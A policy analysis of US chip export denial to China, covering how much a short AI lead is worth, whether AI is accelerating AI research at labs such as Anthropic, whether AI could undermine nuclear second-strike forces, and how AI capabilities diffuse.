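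### The case for a short lead

A lead can be worth protecting even if it never brings dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that every month matters for safety because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. If a lab needs three months to test a model properly, a seven-month lead gives it enough time but a two-month lead does not. Defenders could also use the extra months to find and fix weaknesses before a rival can exploit them. These tasks take much less time than achieving dominance, so a short extension of the lead is more likely to make a difference to them.

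Anthropic adds that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

The safety argument for denial works only if the leader uses its extra time to work on safety. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition already pushes AI companies to cut corners. Much of the pressure on American labs comes from one another, and denying chips to China does not reduce that pressure. The safety case for denial is therefore much stronger if the government can also make its own companies slow down when necessary.

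### Whether seeking a lasting lead provokes conflict

Mueller thinks an AI race is most likely to lead to war through a preventive attack by a state that fears permanent defeat. Its leaders' beliefs matter more than AI's actual capabilities, so even a mistaken fear of American dominance could be dangerous. He cites Japan, which chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation. An American oil embargo had helped create that desperation, so the case is an uncomfortable precedent for denial.

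But China may not see AI that way. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and use them better, in which case attacking American labs would be counterproductive. In a simulation described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This was the moderator's judgment rather than evidence of what Beijing would do. Beijing has answered four years of real chip controls with economic measures rather than force, which is somewhat reassuring. But the American lead has stayed short, so those years don't show how China would react if it expected to fall behind for good.

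Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear of losing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. Denial would fit this approach better if it had a limited aim, such as keeping enough of a lead for safety testing. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead gives China no assurance of such a limit. Mueller warns that rivals trust actions more than words, so announcing a limit would probably reassure Beijing only if Washington stopped tightening its controls once it reached that limit.

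## AI that speeds up AI research as a trigger for denial

A seven-month lead is too short for most of the uses that would justify denial, but AI could lengthen it by speeding up AI research. If the leader's models double the pace of its research while the follower continues at the old pace, the leader makes two years' worth of progress in one. Its lead then grows from seven months to 19 over that year, measured at the old pace. If each new model also speeds up work on the next one, the lead's growth keeps accelerating.

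The follower may soon get the same help. If it builds equally good AI researchers seven months after the leader does, it stays seven months behind. But each month now brings twice as much progress, so the lead is worth more.

### When progress feeds on itself

Economists have a simple model of how research grows. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a lab can get out of a given number of chips, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, leaving out a constant,

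growth rate of S = E^a / S^b.

The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 50% faster. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Human effort grows only as fast as labs can hire. But if AI supplies the effort, E grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for E gives a growth rate of S^(a − b), which rises over time if a/b is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1.

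In 2025 Forethought put this ratio at about 1.2 but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers completely different futures. Suppose a is 0.6 and software efficiency takes six months to double the first time:

| a/b | Time needed for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 137 years |
| 0.8 | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months |
| 3.6 | 12 days |

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of a lab's research, so such estimates have to be based on how software improved as human effort grew. The ratio must eventually fall below 1, since software can't become more efficient forever.

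A measured speed-up isn't enough to tell whether the ratio is above 1. AI might double the pace of research once, but progress could then slow again as ideas get harder to find. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a lab needs more and more help from AI just to stay at a faster pace, because its human workforce still grows at the old rate. Research that stayed twice as fast for several years would therefore be better evidence of feedback than one fast year.

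### The work that AI can't do yet

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a lab gains by automating part of its research. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

When AI's share of the work, f, is 90% and AI does that share ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, people still have to do the other 10%, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

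Figures about code can therefore overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, according to Tom's Hardware, and a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If writing code took up 40% of the time in a research project, an AI that did it instantly would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

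Much of the AI research still left to people depends on judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs improve models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which is hard to do for a skill like choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

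Amdahl's law is only mildly reassuring, though. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, and the limit rises to a hundredfold once AI can do 99% of the work. The law also assumes that the project stays the same, but when coding takes almost no time, researchers can try many more ideas and spend less time choosing among them.

### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and testing new training methods takes a lot of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

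labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Ten times as much labor with the same chips speeds progress up only 3.5 times.

The supply of research compute could decide whether feedback takes off. If a/b is 1.2 when labor and research compute grow together, it is only 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66 when labor grows alone. That is below 1, so progress slows down unless the lab keeps adding chips. The counterargument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If small tests reliably show what will work in a large model, a lab with a fixed number of chips can run a growing number of useful tests, and the ratio goes back up to 1.2. The ratio does not recover this way if the lab has to test its ideas at nearly full scale.

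The value of denial depends on whether chips limit experiments. If they do, withholding chips slows the rival's feedback loop. By Tadepalli's formula, a rival with equal labor and a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so if the rival also had only a tenth as many of these AI researchers, its pace would fall to 10% of the leader's.

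If chips don't limit experiments, progress depends mostly on how capable and fast the AI researchers are, and a rival that has copied the leader's methods can build equally good AI researchers. With fewer chips it can run fewer copies of them, but that may not matter much, since ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one. Denying chips would then do little once the rival had the methods, and the government would do better to protect methods and model weights from theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American lab soon trained an AI that outperforms human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

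There is some reason to think that chips matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, however. It also has growing access to chips, so a Chinese lab under export controls might still hit a bottleneck that Anthropic didn't.

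### How much AI speeds up research now

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

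The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Time horizons are still a poor trigger for denial, because they measure what models can do, not how much they speed up research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a lab's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

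METR got closer to measuring the speed-up itself when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not be surprising.

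The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

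METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

They also disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that these chips account for much of the progress. If he is right, the acceleration from AI alone is less than about 1.4-fold (the square root of 2).

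Even these modest figures imply a large change in how researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, notes that overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, so doubling its pace without faster growth in compute requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, the labor required grows with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Because ideas have also been getting harder to find, she estimates that doubling the pace would now take perhaps ten times as much labor.

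Anthropic's employees informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which fits. But as recently as April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely, and people are generally bad at estimating their own speed-up. If Tadepalli is right, a smaller labor gain combined with extra research compute would also explain the data.

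Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts sharply after METR's study. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's result was the biggest single reason for the change, so these forecasts don't independently confirm it.

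Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, METR's central estimate is not quite enough to justify even perfect denial. A confirmed threefold speed-up would probably justify perfect denial, but it would not justify denial that averts only a quarter of the loss.

### The labs' own thresholds

AI companies have already set thresholds for research automation in their safety policies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

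On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the second threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

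Anthropic's assessments changed quickly. In February it rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

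Other companies have set different thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the "critical" level is reached by either a superhuman AI research scientist or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gave no number. A government that wanted to adopt a company's threshold would have to choose among a twofold speed-up, a fivefold one and an undefined one.

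The companies also chose these thresholds for a different purpose. Crossing Anthropic's threshold commits the company to monitor its AI development more closely, do more security research and produce externally reviewed reports. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop, and it has no direct bearing on whether anyone should sell chips to China.

### What a government could use as a trigger

Governments could base a trigger on the share of research that AI does, the overall speed-up, or the growth in progress per unit of compute.

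| Possible trigger | What it would show | Who can observe it | Why governments may learn late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research work automated | How much work still depends on people | The lab, from its own records, and evaluators it lets in | Labs choose what to count and when to publish it |
| Overall speed-up | Whether AI's help is producing better models faster | The lab, and evaluators who can test unreleased models | A trend takes months of results to establish |
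| Growth in progress per unit of compute | Whether software is improving faster, apart from any growth in chips | The lab, which knows how much compute it used | Outsiders have to guess how much compute went into each model |

The share of a lab's work that AI does is the earliest warning sign but also the least reliable. By Amdahl's law, a lab that has automated 80% of its work could have sped up fivefold or hardly at all, depending on how fast AI does that 80%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share together with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. The compute breakdown would help officials judge whether experiments are short of chips, and so whether denial would work.

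The overall speed-up is closer to what a government needs to know, but it is a lagging indicator. By the time test scores show a faster trend, the lab has already done the research behind it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that at least once it noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. Outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos, and that the faster trend is clear only with the unreleased models included.

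Progress per unit of compute is the best measure for separating the effect of AI speeding up AI research from the effect of buying more chips. But Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, which would make Anthropic's software progress look slower than it was. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, too few for the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights to have covered them.

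Even progress per unit of compute can rise for reasons other than AI, such as more human researchers or more chips for experiments. A government would also need to know about those before treating a rise as a sign of feedback.

Secrecy makes all three harder to use. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable way to protect a lead, but it also hides evidence that officials need to judge the lead's value. The US government can overcome this at home, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. It has no such power over Chinese labs, so it would have to infer how much AI speeds up their research from published models or spying. A trigger based on American labs would therefore mostly show what AI can do for research in general, and would give little warning that a particular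 rival had reached the same point.

### Limits for everyone

AI that speeds up AI research is also an argument for slowing development at home. Denial keeps a rival from automating its research, but it doesn't reduce the risk that an American lab will lose control of AI systems that are building their own successors. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to make such systems safe, and they want an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement.

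Some people inside the labs favor milder limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab commit to "common limits" on capability and cross one only after it has become better at understanding and monitoring its models. He would base them partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports working on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which labs teach models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could make a model much better at research without reaching a limit based on that measure.

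Anthropic says it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since otherwise a pause would just change who leads. Tom's Hardware dismisses the prospect as "obviously not going to happen". A government can force its own companies to comply, but it has to persuade a foreign rival, and denial may make that harder by giving the rival more reason to race. But if denial lengthened the lead, the leader could slow down for a while before the rival agreed to do the same.

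Mutual limits and denial both depend on whether experiments need a lot of chips. If they do, governments could enforce an agreement by capping research compute, an approach Tadepalli thinks his result favors. Inspectors could count the chips, though checking what each lab uses them for would be harder. If experiments don't need many chips, a lab could keep improving its software on hardware it already owns, and neither export controls nor a compute cap would do much to stop it.

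## Whether AI threatens nuclear retaliation

Faster AI research would alarm rival governments most if it led to a way to disarm them. A country that falls behind in AI, trade and conventional weapons can still deter an invasion with nuclear missiles. If AI let one state destroy or block a rival's missiles, the rival could no longer rely on them as a deterrent. That would be the clearest case of AI working as a weapon, and even a lead of a few months might be decisive.

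### What a second strike requires

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could reach the attacker. As long as both sides have one, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, even if one side has many more warheads. The United States divides its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

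In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the end of mutual assured destruction, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could defeat such forces. They described three routes in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the rival's leaders off from their forces or shoot down whatever the rival launches. It would probably combine these. Disrupting communications for an hour might give it time to hunt launchers, and missile defense would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived.

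### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Each may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has failed to prevent retaliation.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's magnetism, and satellite radar that can detect wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) would add satellites with lasers, which can detect submarines up to 200 meters down, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites find. Each part has limits. Wakes show up only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and today's drones have little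 endurance and can't communicate covertly over long distances.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the proposed technologies and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection. Even that improvement is incremental, and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains this partly by noting that software that picks out fainter sounds also raises more false alarms, and that there are fundamental limits to what any algorithm can extract from noisy and deliberately misleading data. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

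Geography also makes missile submarines harder to destroy. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect, so they stay near home in waters that their own ships, aircraft and mines protect. A country can install and maintain new sensors more easily near its own coast than off a distant enemy's, so Stefanick expects the sensors to protect missile submarines more than threaten them for at least 20 years. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt Chinese and Russian missile submarines, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

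From the 1960s to the 1980s, though, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Some Chinese articles now say an AI system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, according to Asia Times. Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

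### Finding mobile launchers

AI may make more difference on land, where satellites can see the trucks that carry missiles. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software that analyzes them immediately would give the attacker a more recent sighting of each launcher, and so a smaller area to hit.

Suppose a launcher drives at 50 kilometers an hour. Thirty minutes after a sighting, it could be anywhere within 25 kilometers, an area of about 1,960 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is only about 55 square kilometers. In published models of such attacks, the attacker blankets the whole area with nuclear warheads, so cutting the delay from 30 minutes to five reduces the area it has to cover by a factor of 36.

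The same arithmetic helps the defender, because a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. Other countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads or building fake launchers, are just as simple. In a crisis, a state might also shoot down the satellites, though that would be very provocative.

Experts disagree about whether AI would see through such tricks. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held on the question in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states could fool the tracking software because most machine learning can be manipulated.

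### Shooting down the survivors

Land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defender has to detect them, predict their paths, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help with all of this, but it would need data on rivals' decoys, and rivals can hide or falsify that data during their tests.

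The number of interceptors also limits US missile defense. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts 44 US interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the military fired four at each warhead, and their misses were independent, it would stop a given warhead about 96% of the time. But 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads, and China has hundreds of missiles. Even the chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63%.

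Pimpale argues that AI could remove this limit by making weapons cheap. An attacker whose missiles cost $1 million each can always afford to overwhelm a defense whose interceptors cost $10 million each, but the defense wins if interceptors cost $100,000. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork.

That isn't enough for his own example, which needs a hundredfold cut in costs, and even a tenfold cut looks hard to reach. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overhead make up 49% to 69% of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The remaining savings would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he thinks AI can also provide, especially in defense, where security rules add a lot of office work. A weaker version of his broader argument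 still holds: a state with much better AI could build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles. But a threatened state wouldn't have to rely on missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, and Fearon notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state could smuggle small bombs into enemy territory.

### Interfering with command and communications

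A state can't retaliate if its leaders don't know about an attack or can't reach their forces. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI wouldn't help an attacker much against the world's deepest bunkers, which are some 700 meters underground, because the hard part is destroying them rather than finding them.

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear retaliation, and the hardest for outsiders to judge. AI is already very good at finding software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos models showed. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright but could use such flaws to cause confusion or delay. The attacker would probably have to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and the intrusion, if discovered, could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon proposes isolating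 the most important systems from other networks much more strictly.

Even a successful hack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff stopped responding. The effects of a cyberattack also fade as engineers repair the damage, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before they are usable again.

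### Ten launchers

Suppose a country has ten launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The attacker destroys nine on average, but its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, that chance rises to about 90%. For n launchers and a probability of p each, the chance of destroying them all is p^n, so it falls quickly as the force grows.

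| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A small improvement in AI can therefore matter a great deal to a country with ten launchers and hardly at all to one with 200.

Treating each launcher's survival as independent overstates the chance that some will survive, because launchers share roads, radios and software. For example, an attacker might have a 50% chance of breaking the radio code that all ten launchers use, which would let it destroy every one, and otherwise destroy each independently with probability 0.8. Each launcher's overall chance of being destroyed is still 0.9, but the chance of losing all ten rises from 35% to about 55%. A defender can reduce this danger by using several kinds of weapons that don't share a weakness, as the US does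 with silos, submarines and bombers.

Decoys, by contrast, make it harder to destroy every launcher. Suppose the country adds ten decoys that nobody can tell from its ten real launchers, and the attacker has enough warheads for 15 of the 20 targets. Even if every strike succeeds, the chance that those 15 include all ten real launchers is only 1.6%.

An attacker also has to be confident in its estimates. Suppose its officials believe they have a 99% chance of success against each of ten launchers, but admit a one-in-five chance that some unknown countermeasure cuts this to 50%. Their chance of succeeding against all ten then falls from 90% to 72%. Testing could reduce that doubt, but a military would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a method works at least 99% of the time. It can't practice on a rival's real forces even once. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably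 estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of steps and no realistic test.

### Disagreements about deterrence

The claim that technology is eroding deterrence is older than today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that states are losing the ability to hide and protect their arsenals from counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Lieber explains that more accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten weapons that rely on concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce abilities and avoid cutting its arsenal.

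In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that the argument has no valid technical basis for American submarines. That seems right, and later work on submarines supports them. But their objection leaves the argument largely intact for missiles in silos and on trucks, which matter more to China and Russia than to the United States.

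Many of the technologies that could help a state find an opponent's nuclear weapons could also help the opponent protect them. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability* examines small satellites, hypersonic weapons, machine learning, cyberweapons and quantum sensors. Together, these could let a state track mobile weapons continuously, but they could also improve the defender's warning, communications and deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI could even become a "fog of war machine" that helps the hider more than the seeker.

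Experts also disagree about how many weapons have to survive to deter an attack. Most academics hold that if an attacker destroys 90% of Russia's arsenal, the remaining 10% still makes the attack a disaster for the attacker, so destroying 90% instead of 80% gains nothing. US policy has long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of retaliation may be enough. Measuring AI cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what risks leaders will accept.

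Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could also weaken leaders' reluctance to strike. Precise missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which he estimates would reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. But that estimate matters only if the strike works, and a president who ordered one would risk retaliation against American cities if it failed.

The best reason to doubt the reassuring view is that AI may advance too quickly for defenders to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on defenders having that time, and they accept that very rapid progress could open a temporary window of vulnerability. A rival would notice thousands of new ocean sensors or interceptors, but it might not notice that an intelligence agency had suddenly become much better at analyzing data it already had. Research feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, therefore raises the military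 risk as well, though armed forces would still need time to test a new method and plan around it.

### Fear before capability

AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it can't disarm anyone. Geist and Lohn point out that a tracking system only has to seem effective to be destabilizing. They add that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works. Their example is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia revealed in 2015, which they see as a response to fears that American missile defenses and precision weapons would leave Russia unable to retaliate.

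A state that fears a disarming strike can build more missiles, spread them out, or prepare to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. It can also let field commanders launch without orders from the capital. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder, but some also make an accident more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented a war by judging the report a malfunction. With less time to decide, or more trust in the system, he might have passed the warning on.

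Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating their warning systems. If so, fear of a rival's AI pushes a state toward riskier uses of its own, which adds to the danger. Brundage warns that, in the extreme case, a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

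### What the warning signs would justify

Chip denial may make it harder for China to find American submarines by slowing Chinese AI. But it also widens the American lead, which gives Beijing more reason to fear an attack that would destroy its nuclear forces. This second danger seems more likely in the near term, since the United States leads in AI and keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than China or Russia does.

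The US Navy could get the most direct evidence by giving an AI system the kinds of data that China might collect and testing whether it can find American submarines on patrol. A reasonable threshold for concern would be the ability to follow most of them at once for weeks, because a single sighting soon goes out of date. The trigger for acting should be much lower, perhaps following two or three for several days, because new submarines and defenses take years to build.

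Meeting that trigger would first justify changing patrol routes, making submarines quieter and deploying decoys. It could also justify denial, mainly of undersea sensors, satellite data and recordings of submarine noise. Participants in RAND's workshops thought sensors would be easier to monitor and control than AI itself. Sonar software probably needs far less compute than a leading chatbot, so a chip ban would do little to prevent this loss. A ban would do more to prevent the cheap mass production that Pimpale describes, if that production takes a lot of AI labor.

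Changes in patrols are harder to interpret. Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so a lasting increase in the number on the road would suggest that their leaders feel less secure. It could also reflect a new training program or a crisis unrelated to AI. Washington would do better to ask Beijing about the increase and check whether U.S. exercises caused it than to tighten export controls.

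A shift to launch on warning would be more urgent because it immediately raises the risk of accidental war. It shows that a state is afraid but doesn't show that anyone can disarm it, so reassurance is the better response. The United States and China made a start in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But governments have not agreed on what such control requires or held sustained talks on putting it into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Horowitz suggests a further agreement modeled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It would give governments a forum to share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning, which could make accidents involving those systems less likely to escalate.

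Arsenal growth is the weakest sign that AI threatens nuclear retaliation. The United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their forces for many reasons, and we would expect China to expand its arsenal whether it fears American AI or just wants more influence. Growth can even be stabilizing if it makes a disarming strike hopeless. A treaty limiting interceptors and tracking satellites might persuade a rival that it needs fewer missiles. Pimpale doubts that the country leading in AI would sign one, since only its rival would gain. That seems too pessimistic, because a rival ready to launch within minutes endangers the leading country too.

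## Signs that AI chips and models can no longer be withheld

Refusing to sell AI chips or models to a rival achieves little once it can get equivalents elsewhere, even if its AI would be dangerous. People who think this has already happened often treat three claims as one: that a particular ability, such as writing working software, has become cheap; that rivals can quickly copy the best models; and that other suppliers sell enough good chips. Each can be true without the others. In late 2026, there was strong evidence that older abilities were cheap, fairly strong evidence that copying was quick, and weak evidence that China had enough chips.

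### Why old abilities get cheap while the frontier moves

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends. Calculations per dollar doubled about every two years, and the calculations needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Multiplied together, the yearly gains (about 1.4 and 2.5) cut the cost by a factor of 3.6 each year. The actual cost of training a model to classify a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

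Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train today, and that cost falls tenfold about every 1.8 years. A company with $100 million can afford it after about 1.8 years, and one with $10 million after about 3.6 years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the company with $1 billion benefits from the same improvements. After 1.8 years its money buys a model that would cost $10 billion today, so it is as far ahead as before. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

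The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds little. Hacking a defended network probably has no such ceiling, because the defenders improve too. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage in direct contests like this can bring a disproportionate reward.

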